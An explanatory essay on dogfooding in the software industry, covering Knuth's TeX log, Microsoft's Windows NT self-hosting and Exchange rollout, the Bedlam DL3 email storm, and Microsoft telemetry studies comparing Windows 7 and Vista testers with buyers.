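# Dogfooding in the software industry, what internal use has caught, and what follows for AI labs

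## What dogfooding is and how it finds defects

Dogfooding is a firm's use of its own product in its daily work, usually before customers get it. For example, the staff of a company that makes a mail program might read their own mail with next month's version. The name is short for "eating your own dog food". Software firms do it mainly to find defects before they can harm customers, and partly to show customers confidence in their products. Microsoft made the practice famous from the late 1980s on, and other software companies took it up. AI labs now use their own models for engineering and research.

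Some writers define dogfooding more broadly than others. *Eating Your Own Dog Food* (Harrison, 2006), an editorial in IEEE Software, applies the term to any company that uses its own products, released or not. A footnote in O'Reilly's *How Google Tests Software* limits it to a firm's internal use of software it has not yet released. In *Microspeak* (2011), the Microsoft Windows developer Raymond Chen noted that purists keep the word for a team that uses its own product, while his colleagues had stretched it to any use of a prerelease product "in a production environment", meaning for work that counts. The Windows team installs a recent build (a runnable version compiled from the code at a given moment) on its own computers and on a busy file server. The Office team writes its documents in a recent build of Office. Programmers use a separate term, self-hosting, for developing a system on machines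 that run its current build.

All of these uses involve real work, which defects can disrupt. Chen described a prerelease mail server that ran on a prerelease version of Windows. When one exposed a bug in the other, the whole Windows division lost its email until somebody found the cause. He thought the outages were frustrating but rare, and well worth it because each was a problem that customers would then not have.

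### Origins of the name and the practice

Harrison had heard two stories about the origin of the name "dogfooding" and did not choose between them. In one, the actor Lorne Greene told viewers in television advertisements for Alpo dog food that he fed it to his own dogs. Harrison placed these advertisements in the 1980s, while others put them in the 1970s. In the other story, the president of Kal Kan Pet Food ate a can of the company's product every year at the shareholders' meeting. Both stories are about showing confidence in a product rather than finding faults in it.

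The best-known early case in computing is largely the same. On 1 February 1980 Apple's president, Mike Scott, sent the whole company a memo titled *No More Typewriters* (Scott, 1980). Apple was to stop buying and leasing typewriters immediately and have none left by 1 January 1981. Employees who gave theirs up for an Apple II with the Apple Writer program would get first priority on the company's new high-performance machines. "Let's prove it inside before we try and convince our customers," Scott wrote, but he did not ask anyone to report what went wrong.

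The phrase entered the industry through Microsoft. According to GeekWire, which reported a podcast interview with the former Microsoft executive Paul Maritz, it began with Jim Harris, the company's first head of sales to computer manufacturers. Harris liked to end presentations by asking, "Yes, but will the dogs eat the dog food?", where the dogs were the customers. In 1988 Maritz was in charge of LAN Manager, a networking product with almost no customers. He adapted the phrase in an email telling his team that, since they had no users, they would have to use the product themselves. Brian Valentine, who took up the challenge, set up an internal server named "dogfood", and the word spread from there. Maritz's reason differs from Scott's, because he needed people to run the software and hit its faults, and only his staff were available.

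A year later the computer scientist Donald Knuth published the fullest early account of what such use reveals. He had written the typesetting program TeX to print his own books, and for ten years he logged every change he made to it. In *The Errors of TeX*, Knuth (1989) concluded that the designer of a new system must also be its "first large-scale user" and should write the first manual. He thought hundreds of improvements would never have occurred to him if he had not done both.

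Knuth debugged TeX for 18 days in March 1978 and made 237 entries in his log. By the end, TeX passed a five-page test that he had condensed from the book he meant to typeset, which included nearly every typographical difficulty in the book. Between 13 May and 22 June he typed about 250 pages of the book itself and made 69 more entries. Of these, 29 were bugs, even though he had drawn his test from the same book. The other 40 were "enhancements", his word for changes that he could have refused to make, or roughly one for every six pages. These figures do not carry over to a company, because Knuth was one professor with one program and he counted second thoughts as errors.

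### How it differs from tests, beta programmes and loyalty

In a scripted test, someone decides beforehand what to do with the program and what should happen, whereas a dogfooder decides only what job to get done. The programmer Joel Spolsky described the difference in *What is the Work of Dogs in this Country?* (Joel on Software, 2001). His company, Fog Creek, was about three weeks from shipping CityDesk, a program for building websites, and had tested it by pulling down every menu and checking that each command worked. When Spolsky took a build home and tried to make a site, he ran into faults within a minute that stopped him. After fixing those, he found 45 more problems in one Sunday afternoon using only the most basic features, though he admitted that many were inconveniences more than defects.

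Tests can be better than real use at finding bugs. Knuth got his best results from what he called torture tests, programs so perverse that no sane user would write them, and he thought a nastier test in 1978 would have caught several dozen of the bugs that surfaced later. But tests could not have led him to many of the enhancements he made to TeX. A test compares the output with the right output, and in 1978 Knuth did not yet know what TeX should produce, so he had to look at finished pages and judge them. He knew by the time he rewrote the program in 1982, and he switched to torture tests. Dogfooding is therefore most useful while people are still working out what the product should do, and scripted tests are most useful once they know.

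A beta test gives a prerelease version to people outside the firm, whose machines and habits differ from those of its staff. Knuth ran out of ideas for improving TeX around page 500 of the 700-page book. By then he had given 45 copies of a draft manual to volunteers who had promised him comments, and they made mistakes he had not foreseen and wanted things he had not thought of. "New users find new bugs," he wrote. But the firm has less control over outside testers than over employees, whom it can tell to use the product all day and whose crashes it can examine in person.

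Dogfooding is different from brand loyalty. In 2003 InfoWorld columnist Tom Yager dismissed as irrelevant the car dealers who make their salespeople drive the brand they sell, along with Coca-Cola's ban on Pepsi in its offices. The salesperson did not build the car, and no engineer is waiting for a fault report. Yager took Microsoft's use of Windows more seriously because the company's project leads were free to choose something else. Free choice is a sound test for deciding whether to buy Windows, but compulsory use is better for finding defects, because the staff who would switch to a rival product are the ones with the most to complain about.

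Buytaert's *Excessive dogfooding and zealotism* listed both kinds of benefit for Drupal, the website software whose developers run their own sites on it. Using Drupal gives them evidence that it works, and they can quickly fix what annoys them. Buytaert also thought Harrison's arguments against overdoing it were good. At the extreme, overdoing it means that a firm uses only what it has made itself.

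### The order of release

Firms usually release a new version in stages. The team that builds it uses it first, then the rest of the staff, then outside volunteers, then a small share of ordinary customers, and finally everyone. Engineers call each group a release ring. Versions for volunteers are called alpha if they are early and rough, and beta if they are closer to finished. Ordinary customers have not agreed to report anything, so the maker relies on telemetry, the usage and failure data that software sends back automatically.

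Redmond Channel Partner's *How Microsoft Eats Its Own Dogfood* (2002) describes three separate networks on which Microsoft ran new software in stages. The product team ran the software on its own network until it had stayed up 99.9 per cent of the time for two weeks, which allows about 20 minutes of failure. The IT department then moved it to a network of 6,000 users and, after a full week of high availability there, began a gradual rollout across the company. For the second beta of its next Exchange mail server, Microsoft aimed for about 15,000 mailboxes.

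The uptime thresholds between those networks are good at catching servers that crash, but they don't catch servers that keep running and do the wrong thing. The firm depends on its employees to notice those errors.

### Four conditions

Internal use stops a defect only if staff encounter it (exposure), see it as a fault (recognition) and tell someone who can deal with it (reporting), and the firm then acts (response). Any of these steps can fail even when the others succeed.

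**Exposure.** In *Eating Your Own Dogfood*, the Unix advocate Jon "maddog" Hall recalled that Digital Equipment Corporation's product managers for Unix did not use Unix. They used Microsoft Windows at their desks and VMS, another Digital operating system, for serious editing, so they would not encounter any defects in Digital's Unix.

People who know a program well work around its faults and stop noticing them. Spolsky spent a day copying one New York Times page into CityDesk by hand, tracking down 35 pictures behind about 65 links. He gave up and went out to weed the garden, and only then realized that the program should do this itself. He wrote the code, which cut the job to half a minute. A more patient employee might have kept copying the pictures by hand.

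A defect that everyone in the office has seen, such as a mail program occasionally dropping an attachment, can go unreported because each person assumes a colleague has already told the developers. Spolsky avoided this at Fog Creek by calling the team into the kitchen on Monday morning and going over what he had found, which is easy to do in a small company.

Spolsky had earlier worked at Juno Online Services, whose product was an email program. The president and a couple of others used it at home, while the remaining 175 or so employees used Microsoft Outlook. They knew Juno's program was poor, but management would not let them improve it, and for two years the team worked only on better ways to show advertisements. The president had insisted on six pop-up advertisements until he saw all six at home and decided that two might be enough.

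Juno is also a case of failed exposure. Spolsky explains that the staff avoided the program because it was unpleasant, and it stayed unpleasant because they weren't allowed to fix it. A firm that ignores reports will eventually stop getting them. Jeff Atwood mentions the same problem in Coding Horror's *The Difficulty of Dogfooding*. On some team projects, he could hardly bring himself to use the software he was helping to write, and he had no authority to change it because he wasn't the project manager.

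Daily use may also make a team more willing to act on complaints from outside. A contributor to the magazine of USENIX, an association of computing professionals, recalled a group in which everyone, not only the operating-system developers, had to run the latest version of the group's own Unix. When a customer reported a fault, its members tended to believe it, usually because they had already hit it themselves. He thought the worst answer was "It works for me", especially from an administrator whose machine and software differed from the user's. He added that he could not prove the practice had improved quality. Spolsky and Knuth could not prove it either, because each described his own product and had no comparable team that had gone without the practice.

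### The arithmetic of exposure

Exposure is the one condition that lends itself to calculation. Suppose that a share *e* of all users would trigger a certain defect in the normal course of their work, and that *N* employees use the product. If the staff are a random sample of users, each employee has a chance of 1 − *e* of missing the defect. If they also meet it or miss it independently of one another, the chance that all *N* miss it is (1 − *e*)^*N*. The chance that at least one of them meets it is therefore

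1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*.

The table works this out for a firm with 2,000 employees and 100 million customers.

| Share of users who would trigger the defect | Chance that at least one of 2,000 staff meets it | Customers who would meet it, out of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 86% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 18% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 2% | 1,000 |

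Employees will probably encounter a defect that affects one user in 1,000, but not one that affects one in 10,000, even though the rarer defect would still affect 10,000 customers. To have a 95 per cent chance of encountering it, the firm would need about 30,000 employees using the product. This is a reason to release an update to a fraction of ordinary customers after the staff and before everyone else. If one per cent of the 100 million customers get the update first, about 100 of them will encounter the rarer defect, and the firm can withhold the update from the rest if it notices those 100 failures among a million users.

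These are the chances that at least one employee encounters a defect. The chance of a report is lower, because an employee must also recognise the defect and report it. If half of the employees who encounter a defect recognise it, and a fifth of those report it, only a tenth of encounters produce a report. For the defect that affects one user in 1,000, the chance of at least one report would then be 18 per cent, compared with an 86 per cent chance of at least one encounter.

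Both assumptions behind the formula are generous. Employees are not a random sample of customers, because their usage profile (the mix of tasks, machines, settings, languages and habits in a group of users) is different. Microsoft later measured such differences between Windows testers and buyers. In the formula, *e* should therefore be the share of *staff* who would trigger the defect. Suppose that a program crashes only on computers set to Arabic, and that no employee's computer is. Then *e* is zero, and the chance of exposure is 1 − (1 − 0)^*N* = 0, whether the company has 2,000 employees or 200,000.

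Employees also don't encounter defects independently of one another. If a firm issues everyone the same laptop with the same settings, the 2,000 employees amount to a single user for any defect that depends on the laptop or the settings, because either all of them will encounter it or none will.

Knuth once measured how much of a program real use can leave untested. In the 1960s he wrote a small compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run, and counted how often each of its instructions ran. When it compiled a large, real application, more than half of the instructions never ran. That code could have been nonsense and the application would still have compiled correctly, however many times he repeated the run. A deliberately difficult test program reduced the unused part to 10 per cent and exposed numerous new bugs. After adding a few more statements to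 the test, he reached every instruction except one, which he proved could never run and removed.

The remedy is variety, and a single employee can supply a lot of it. In Microsoft's *Sampling every flavor of dogfood in the store* (2005), Chen recalled that everybody on the Windows 95 project self-hosted and upgraded regularly, but he made it a rule never to install the system the same way twice. One time he would leave out the WordPad editor and choose an odd network adapter; another time he would install no networking and try to add it afterwards. Early in the project, nearly every installation hit some strange problem that his colleagues' installations had not eliminated, and a developer would come to his office to work out what had happened.

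Chen could vary his answers to the setup questions, but he could not use the software as someone in another occupation would. Atwood's example was an application for stockbrokers. Its developers can install it on every machine they own, but they won't spend the day trading shares with it.

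## Microsoft from 1988 to 1997: LAN Manager, Windows NT and Exchange

When Paul Maritz told his team in 1988 to use LAN Manager themselves, Microsoft had very few other users to learn from. According to OS/2 Museum's *1990 Networking*, Microsoft supplied version 1.0 only to hardware makers, mainly 3Com, which sold it as part of its own 3+Open network. Microsoft did not sell boxed copies directly until 1990, so an office with a faulty network would probably have complained to 3Com first.

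The internal server that Brian Valentine set up exposed the developers to LAN Manager's faults. Staff reached it by typing \\dogfood (two backslashes mark a server's name on Microsoft networks), and anyone who kept files there lost access to them when LAN Manager failed. Maritz did not name any particular fault they found this way. GeekWire partly credits internal use for Microsoft's later victory over Novell, then the market leader in office networks. That is weak evidence that using LAN Manager internally helped, because by the time Microsoft beat Novell it had moved LAN Manager's functions into Windows NT, a different product whose development is much better documented.

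### Building Windows NT on Windows NT

Windows NT was an operating system, the program that controls a computer and runs all the others on it. Microsoft began writing it from scratch in 1988 under Dave Cutler, whom Bill Gates had hired from Digital Equipment Corporation, and shipped it in 1993. It grew to 4.3 million lines of code and cost more than $150 million, as Zachary (1993), in *Climbing the Peak*, reported for the Wall Street Journal. Zachary later told the whole story in his book *Showstopper!*

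The team first wrote NT on computers running OS/2, a system that Microsoft was developing with IBM. Cutler found OS/2 "abysmal", and in Thurrott's *Dave Cutler Talks NT, Cairo, and More* he recalled that the team "couldn't wait to dogfood". From February 1991 he insisted that his programmers, who eventually numbered over 200 with the testers, use NT for their work. According to Thurrott's *Programming Windows*, the build lab, where a few engineers assembled the system, also moved to NT in March, so Microsoft was now using NT to build NT. These early versions had only a command line, but graphics followed later that year, and the first build with networking arrived in mid-August.

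Each cycle took about a day. The programmers submitted their changes, the builders combined them by hand into a system that could start, and the whole team installed the result. jmmv.dev's *Windows NT peeking into the cradle* (2023), an engineer's review of *Showstopper!*, explains that Windows build numbers count these builds, so build 1057, sold as NT 3.51, was the 1,057th. According to Zachary, most projects at the time combined their parts only occasionally.

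The first problems to appear were broken builds. If one programmer changes the format in which the file system returns a date, but the code that displays the date still expects the old format, the combined system may not compile or start, even though each part works on its author's machine. The builders find out that morning and have only one day's changes to search for the cause. If the team had waited three months to combine the parts, they would have had to find this conflict among thousands of others.

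A build that started could still crash once people worked on it, and 200 people would find such a crash much sooner than one person would. If a fault crashed the machine once in every 1,600 hours of use, one person working eight hours a day would hit it about once in 200 working days. A team of 200 would put in 1,600 hours every day, so it would hit the fault about once a day on average, and the chance that nobody would hit it in a working week would be under one per cent.

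Some clashes between components appear only when they run together during real work, for example when a programmer compiles code stored on a server while the screen redraws. Daily use produced these combinations without anyone having to think of them. Once the team had networking, a server crash stopped everyone's work at once.

A programmer who caused a fault usually suffered from it too, because his own computer ran the same build. His colleagues could not work either, and they knew whose code had changed the day before. Cutler was also affected. For his 50th birthday, the team framed a piece of the office wall he had destroyed when a new build failed to run on his machine. When Zachary visited on 3 May 1993, the build was not ready at 10:20 a.m. and Cutler was shouting at the builders about the wasted time. A stopped machine was obvious to its user, so noticing these failures at Microsoft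 did not depend on anyone recognising a subtle defect or remembering to file a report.

In the last week of April 1993 the team fixed 1,132 bugs and found 713 new ones that were serious enough to fix. Fixes often caused further bugs, and the leaders checked the bug count every morning to see whether it was rising or falling. David Thomson, one of Cutler's aides, told Zachary that the team would be "doomed" if the count increased for too long.

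In Hardcore Software's *012. I Shipped, Therefore I Am*, former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky recalls that by the time Microsoft gave NT to outside developers in July 1992, each day's build was reliable enough for the team to work on and as solid as anything else the company was making. Nightly testing contributed to this as well as self-hosting. Every night the testers put the new build on 200 computers and made it do things that rarely happen in an office, such as reading and writing separate files simultaneously until morning. On a great night, only 2 per cent of the machines failed. Zachary does not separate the 713 bugs into those found by the testers and those found through the programmers' own use, so we cannot tell how many of them a team with only the nightly tests would have missed.

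### What the NT programmers did not meet

Cutler wanted NT to run on two kinds of processor, Intel's and one made by Mips. Most of the programmers' desktop computers were Intel machines. Left to themselves, the programmers would have used and fixed the Intel version and let the Mips version decay, so Cutler set rules to prevent this. He had them write for other processors first, according to jmmv.dev, and the tests had to pass on Mips before launch. They once persuaded the chief builder, Mitchell Duncan, to give them the latest Intel code separately, but Cutler reversed the decision the next morning.

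Compatibility with existing Windows programs was harder to get right, and self-hosting could easily miss the problems. Buyers expected NT to run the software they already owned, but operating-system programmers mostly use editors and compilers. Mark Felton's team of nine tested 200 selected Windows programs. Many misbehaved, and some ran worse on a newer build than on the previous one. In early May 1993, weeks before shipping, a fifth of the 200 still fell short of "good", and the desktop publishing program Aldus PageMaker would not print under certain circumstances. Microsoft assigned more testers. According to jmmv.dev, the breakthrough was a tool that recorded every request a program made to the system, so that developers could replay the sequence on NT and see where it went wrong.

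It is less clear whether internal use missed NT's problems with speed and memory. Customers who previewed NT in 1992 told Gates that it was too slow and needed too much memory. He had wanted it to run on computers with 8 megabytes and conceded that most would need 12 to 16. Reviewers of the finished product called it "too big, too slow". The team may well have noticed this on their own machines, since Gates asked about performance constantly, but Cutler had decided to make the system correct first and fast later. The problems persisted more because the team deliberately put off fixing them than because internal use failed to reveal them.

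### Moving the company's mail to Exchange

Microsoft sold Microsoft Mail for years while its own staff relied on a different mail system, based on Xenix, the company's version of Unix. They had used the Xenix system since July 1982. Sinofsky, then Gates's technical assistant, describes the arrangement in Hardcore Software's *021. Expanding Breadth versus Coherency*. Employees did use Microsoft Mail's companion program for scheduling meetings.

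To read mail on Xenix, employees had to turn to a separate terminal and keyboard. Raymond Chen recalls in Microsoft's *You kids are so cute, thinking you invented email* that two developers therefore wrote a program that fetched the mail to a PC and deleted it from the server. If the PC's hard disk then failed, the mail was lost. Employees invented various ways to protect themselves, and Sinofsky remembers how much time they spent just keeping their mail working. Making copies became a habit for people who could have demanded or built a safer mail system.

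The replacement was Exchange, a mail server for large organisations that ran on Windows NT. Microsoft moved its own mail to it between 1993 and 1996, and Steve Ballmer set the goal of having the whole company use it before any customer paid for it. The Exchange team ran the newest build, while a larger group of partner teams and friends used slightly older, steadier ones. The IT department then moved everyone else off Xenix. When a server failed, pagers went off and developers ran to the office to fix it. Sinofsky says the internal use lasted about two years. Microsoft dates the first release, Exchange 4.0, to 2 April 1996, though its Exchange team says nobody is certain of the day.

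Sinofsky considers this the true start of Microsoft's business with large companies. He also points out that, despite this internal use, running Exchange was one of the hardest things Microsoft asked of its customers, and by all accounts nearly impossible to get right "unless you were the dogfood team". The developers kept the mail flowing because they could repair the code themselves. Their skill hid difficulties that a bank's mail administrator had to handle with only the manual and a support line.

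### The Bedlam DL3 storm

On the morning of 14 October 1997, a Microsoft employee noticed they were on a mailing list called Bedlam DL3 and wrote to the whole list asking to be removed. Others used "reply all" to write "Me too!" or to tell everyone to stop using it, and these messages also went to every member.

Larry Osterman, a Microsoft programmer, explained the failure in Microsoft's *Me Too!* (2004). A developer in the IT department had created four lists while working on a tool for communicating with employees, and each contained about a quarter of the company's mailboxes. Osterman gives the size of Bedlam DL3 as 13,000 in most places and 25,000 in one, and calculates with 13,000. If *R* people reply to a list of *N* members, the servers must deliver *R* × *N* messages. He assumed 1,000 replies:

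1,000 × 13,000 = 13,000,000

He also assumed that a fifth of those who replied had set their mail program to request a receipt from each recipient, which adds

200 × 13,000 = 2,600,000

The total is 15.6 million messages in about an hour. He estimated the traffic at 195 gigabytes, mostly addresses. Besides the list name that users saw, each message carried a hidden list of its actual recipients, and he assumed 130 recipients at 100 bytes each. He described 130 as a tenth of the list, but a tenth of 13,000 is 1,300, which would make the traffic ten times larger. Both totals are rough calculations from assumed inputs, although later writers repeat the 15 million messages and the 195 gigabytes as if someone had measured them.

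Osterman believed that Exchange could have handled 15.6 million messages easily. The worse problem was a bug in the message transfer agent, the part of Exchange that passes mail between servers. The agent crashed on any message with more than 8,000 recipients, but only after processing the first 8,000. When the staff restarted it, the message was still in the queue, so it sent the message to the same 8,000 people and crashed again, without ever reaching the other 5,000. Shutting the agent down didn't help, because messages piled up elsewhere on the server and reached it as soon as it came back.

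People who were not on the list were also affected. Bliss (2013), then writing Exchange training courses at Microsoft, recalls in *I Survived Bedlam3* waiting 45 minutes for a message to reach a colleague. Microsoft had just installed Exchange 5.0 internally. The team repaired the transfer agent and cleared the queues, but recovery took two days of constant work.

Ordinary use by a small group would not have exposed this bug, because a message to 7,999 people went through and the Exchange team alone could not have filled a list of 8,001. Exposing it took a company-wide installation, a list that nobody had meant for mail, and about a thousand irritated employees. A tester who thought of it could have found the crash in an afternoon by sending one message to 10,000 dummy mailboxes.

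Exchange had been on sale for 18 months by then, so internal use caught the problem late. Osterman's colleagues responded by adding a limit on the number of recipients per message, which administrators could set for a whole site. Bliss also lists changes that let administrators hide lists from users and stop a storm once it had begun, and that made the mail program warn people who were about to write to a large group.

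### The storm of 2006

Nine years later another flood of email hit Microsoft's servers, which Osterman described in Microsoft's *It's Bedlam all over again…* (2006). All 2,500 members of an internal list had permission, by mistake, to send mail in the list's name. One of them did so, then tried to recall the message with an Outlook feature that tries to delete it from other people's mailboxes. Each recipient's copy of Outlook reported to the sender whether the recall had worked. Because the sender was the list, each of the 2,500 reports went to all 2,500 members, producing 6.25 million messages. At about 6 kilobytes each, they totaled about 36 gigabytes.

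Mail backed up for several hours, but the servers did not crash, and people kept using them while the queues drained. Some of the servers already ran Exchange 2007, which Microsoft had not yet released. Osterman was impressed. The comparison with Bedlam overstates what the 1997 repairs achieved, though, because the 2006 flood was about two-fifths the size of his estimate for Bedlam and the hardware was nine years newer. The list of 2,500 was also far too short to trigger the old crash, which occurred at 8,000 recipients. The 2006 storm shows that the servers had more capacity, but it provides little evidence about whether the fix for that crash worked.

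The new limits and warnings did not end such storms. In January 2019, a reply-all thread reached more than 11,000 Microsoft employees, according to CBS News' *More than 11,000 at Microsoft said to be ensnared…*, and veterans recognised it at once.

By the time of Exchange 2010, Microsoft had made internal use a formal condition of release, and its IT department had to approve a version before the developers could ship it. The department began trying early versions on a separate network in November 2008, started moving the company's working mailboxes in February 2009 and finished that September, two months before the official launch. Because the department's approval was required, its complaints carried a weight that those of Juno's employees never had.

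### What it cost the staff

Running an unfinished operating system or mail server takes time from people's other work. If a server fails for an hour and stops a team of 200, the firm could lose up to 200 working hours. Such failures continued long after the NT project. In 2002 Microsoft's chief information officer, Rick Devenuti, told a conference that the product team's own network tended to be down a lot, Redmond Channel Partner reported.

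Dogfooding also burdens some teams more than others. Exchange outages disrupted teams that were trying to finish their own products, while the Exchange developers at least got the bug reports they needed. Sinofsky, who went through this later while building Outlook, calls the process "brutal" for those other teams but doubts that there was another way to do it.

People on the NT project slept under their desks, marriages failed, and a graphics programmer named Walter Moore fell so far behind that he quit. Zachary traces the worst of this to a promise to give outside developers a working kit by 7 July 1992. That deadline would have kept the team working weekends even without dogfooding. Daily builds did add to the strain, since the builders had to produce them on weekends too, and programmers woke Duncan, who was asleep under his desk, to demand another.

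### The upgrade that nobody in the company made

Early access to Microsoft's software also meant that its staff didn't upgrade the way customers did. Tony Scott, the company's chief information officer (Microsoft 2008), told Forbes in December 2008 that Microsoft had tended not to go through what its customers did. "We were always upgrading from a beta, not from production disk to production disk," he said.

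A customer who upgrades from one retail version of Office to the next runs the finished installer over years of old settings, add-ons and files. Microsoft's *A 200,000+ Desktop Deployment* describes how the IT department installed Office 2003 on employees' computers in several rounds, from the first beta to the final version. By the time the final installer existed, the old retail version was gone from those machines. Employees could have gone through an upgrade like the customer's only in their first step, when they moved from the old version to an early beta with an unfinished installer.

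Hardly any employees could therefore encounter a defect in the final retail upgrade, however many people Microsoft employed. Chen's varied installations could have caught one only if he had started each time from an old retail disc. To find such defects, some employees could keep the last retail version until the new one is finished, and then upgrade as a customer would. The only drawback is that fewer people would try the new builds.

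Devenuti had mentioned other differences. Microsoft bought almost everything from itself, so its IT department had little trouble with other makers' systems. Microsoft also let employees install what they liked, while many companies lock their computers down, and its IT department could call the developers whenever something broke.

### The defects these cases support

The evidence that internal use caught faults is strongest for integration faults. NT's programmers combined all their parts every day and then had to work on the result, and the record describes builds that failed and fixes that broke something else. Internal use also exposed frequent crashes, although NT's nightly stress tests targeted the same faults and nobody counted which method found more. The evidence for failures under the load of a large organisation is a single email storm, Bedlam DL3, which happened after Exchange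 was on sale. It is still persuasive, because the fault needed more than 8,000 mailboxes on one list and few of Microsoft's customers could have had a list that large.

In all three cases, the staff's use was at least as hard on the software as the customers' use. Microsoft's programmers ran less stable builds than any buyer would, and its mail system was bigger than most. Customers demanded more of PageMaker and the retail upgrade than staff did, and the staff's years of daily use helped very little.

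## How Windows 7 testers differed from buyers

By the time Microsoft was preparing Windows 7, it could measure how its testers differed from its customers, using telemetry collected with owners' consent on how people used their computers and how often something failed. *Characterizing the Differences Between Pre- and Post- Release Versions of Software* (Li, Kivett and colleagues, 2011) used this telemetry to compare computers that ran Windows 7 before its release with computers that ran it afterwards.

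The people who ran Windows 7 before release were mainly beta users. The study uses staff data only once, to estimate from the machines of about 2,000 Windows engineers how much Microsoft's fixes had reduced failures. It is therefore direct evidence about beta users but only indirect evidence about dogfooding. It is still relevant because the same Microsoft team also tried its methods on the company's own staff and got a worse result.

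### What Microsoft measured

The sample had 1.4 million machines running the finished Windows 7, 24,000 running one pre-release version and 34,000 running a later one. Microsoft drew them at random from consenting users around the world in 2009 and 2010. Many large companies, banks and government agencies refuse to send Microsoft data from their machines, so the buyers in this study are ordinary consumers.

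Li and colleagues counted each machine's failures in the first seven hours of active use after installation, meaning time when somebody was typing, moving the mouse or otherwise giving the computer input. They counted application crashes, in which a program stops with an error; application hangs, in which a program does not respond for at least five seconds and the user closes it; and system crashes, which force a restart. After release, application crashes were about three times as common as hangs and 27 times as common as system crashes. The team left out the 1 per cent of machines with the most failures, because some pre-release machines run automated tests that can fail many times in a few minutes.

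To decide what to compare, the researchers asked five of Microsoft's reliability experts which features of a computer or its use might affect failures. The experts named 27, and the telemetry covered 18 of them, including memory size, the number of processors and whether the machine was a laptop. A statistical model ranked the 18 by how strongly they were associated with failures. The number of applications a person ran came first by a wide margin. The next four were whether the manufacturer had installed Windows, whether the machine was in a language region that Microsoft anonymized as "Locale 2", whether it ran 64-bit Windows, and whether it was in "Locale 6". The researchers used only these five partly for lack of space, and the sixth feature, the number of storage drives, scored almost as high as the fifth.

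### How the testers differed

Testers and buyers differed on all five.

| Characteristic | Application crashes among buyers | Testers compared with buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of applications run | 3.1 times as frequent for the heaviest users as for light ones | Ran more |
| Windows pre-installed by the manufacturer | 0.76 times the rate on machines whose owners had replaced an older system | Almost none |
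| Locale 2 | 0.69 times the average outside the six largest markets | Fewer |
| 64-bit Windows | 0.80 times the 32-bit rate | Fewer |
| Locale 6 | 1.13 times the average outside the six largest markets | More |

Each of these differences would make testers' applications crash more often than buyers', even if both groups ran the same version of Windows.

Li and colleagues think testers ran more applications because more of them were skilled and confident with computers. The gap was small. The two distributions differed by at most 5 percentage points for one pre-release version and 7 for the other. With samples this big, though, even these differences are far larger than chance would produce.

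Machines with Windows pre-installed were a bigger problem. Manufacturers put Windows on new computers after Microsoft has finished it, so almost no such machines exist before release. The few in the pre-release data probably belonged to manufacturers rehearsing the process and probably lacked up-to-date drivers and applications. Yet many buyers get Windows with a new computer. These buyers ran and installed fewer programs than people who replaced an older version of Windows themselves, which may be why their machines failed less.

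Differences in language region matter most for finding defects. People in Locale 2 and Locale 6 used double-byte languages, a group that includes Chinese, and ran a good deal of local software. About 3,000 of the modules (files of program code) that crashed in Locale 2, or 25 per cent, crashed nowhere else in the world. In Locale 6 it was about 8,000, or 35 per cent. Testers outside these regions could have used Windows 7 for years without hitting any of these crashes. The paper also warns that Microsoft could overlook them even after they were reported, if it ranked failures by their worldwide frequency.

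Offering a translation did not bring in the missing testers. The second pre-release version was available in Locale 2's language but not in Locale 6's, yet Locale 2's share of the testers fell while Locale 6's rose. The authors suggest this was because the pre-release versions were effectively free and people in Locale 6 may have been keener on free software.

### How far off the predictions were

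Before release, Microsoft wanted to know how often the finished product would fail. It usually took the failure rate on pre-release machines and adjusted it for the faults that developers had since fixed. For that adjustment it used the 2,000 engineers, who kept the same machines and habits from one version to the next, so the team attributed any change in their failure rate to the fixes.

Averaged over the three kinds of failure, the predictions were off by about 36 per cent for the first pre-release version and 89 per cent for the second, even though the second was closer to the finished product. Li and colleagues attribute the errors to differences in usage, which the table above makes plausible. The estimate of the fixes' effect may also have contributed. If developers had mostly repaired faults that Windows engineers seldom met, the engineers' machines would have shown too little improvement.

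The same team had earlier got misleading results of a different kind from testers of Windows Vista, the version before Windows 7. Xue, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting the Reliability of Mass-Market Software in the Marketplace*, describe how Vista seemed to fail more often with each new version, from the second beta to the release candidate to the finished product. Developers had made thousands of reliability improvements in the meantime, so a manager who trusted the raw figures would have concluded that the fixes were making Vista worse. In fact, many people who installed the second beta hardly used it. In the first 15 days, only 6 per cent of their machines ran ten or more programs besides the ones that came with Windows, compared with 44 per cent of buyers' machines. Some of the little-used machines probably belonged to hardware and software companies running automated tests. Failures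 rose as the later versions went to people who used them properly.

Vista's beta testers ran fewer programs than buyers, while Windows 7's testers ran more. The Vista study measured this over 15 calendar days and the Windows 7 study over seven active hours, so idle machines affect the Vista figures more. Even so, Microsoft could not have applied one correction for the difference between testers and buyers to every release.

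Testers of Vista's first service pack, a large update that Microsoft released in 2008, happened to use it much as buyers later did. The uncorrected prediction was off by only 3 per cent for application crashes and 17 per cent for hangs.

### Correcting the figures by reweighting

Microsoft could in theory have picked testers who resembled its buyers. The Windows team found this impractical, because other companies need pre-release versions to check their own products and anyone can pass on a copy through file sharing. It corrected the figures afterwards, using a method that Xue and colleagues had developed. The method has four steps:

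1. Choose the characteristics that affect failures.
2. Sort the buyers' machines into groups with similar characteristics and note each group's share of all buyers.
3. Count some of the testers' machines more than once, until each group has the same share among testers as among buyers.
4. Recalculate the average failure rate from this enlarged sample.

Suppose that heavy users have 3 failures per 100 hours and light users have 1. Among 100 testers, 60 are heavy users and 40 are light, whereas only 20 per cent of buyers are heavy users. The raw prediction is

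0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 failures per 100 hours.

To match the buyers, the team counts each heavy tester once and each light tester six times. That gives 60 heavy and 240 light users, or 20 and 80 per cent, and the prediction becomes

(60 × 3 + 240 × 1) / 300 = 1.4 failures per 100 hours.

The raw prediction of 2.2 was 57 per cent too high, although every tester's record was accurate. Recruiting ten times as many testers would not have corrected it if 60 per cent of them were still heavy users.

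The correction is right only if light testers have failures as often as light buyers do. A volunteer who runs three programs may know how to avoid problems that a customer with the same three programs would not, and counting the volunteer six times will not reveal that difference.

For Windows 7, the team used ten groups. When it tried more, some had no machines. The largest group, with 36 per cent of buyers, ran fairly few applications on 32-bit Windows outside the two locales. The smallest, with 0.6 per cent, ran 64-bit Windows in Locale 2.

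Li and colleagues report that the correction improved accuracy by about 78 per cent for the first pre-release version and 51 per cent for the second. If that means the errors shrank by those fractions, they fell from 36 to about 8 per cent and from 89 to about 44 per cent, so the second prediction was still far off. This reading fits the 59 per cent overall improvement they report.

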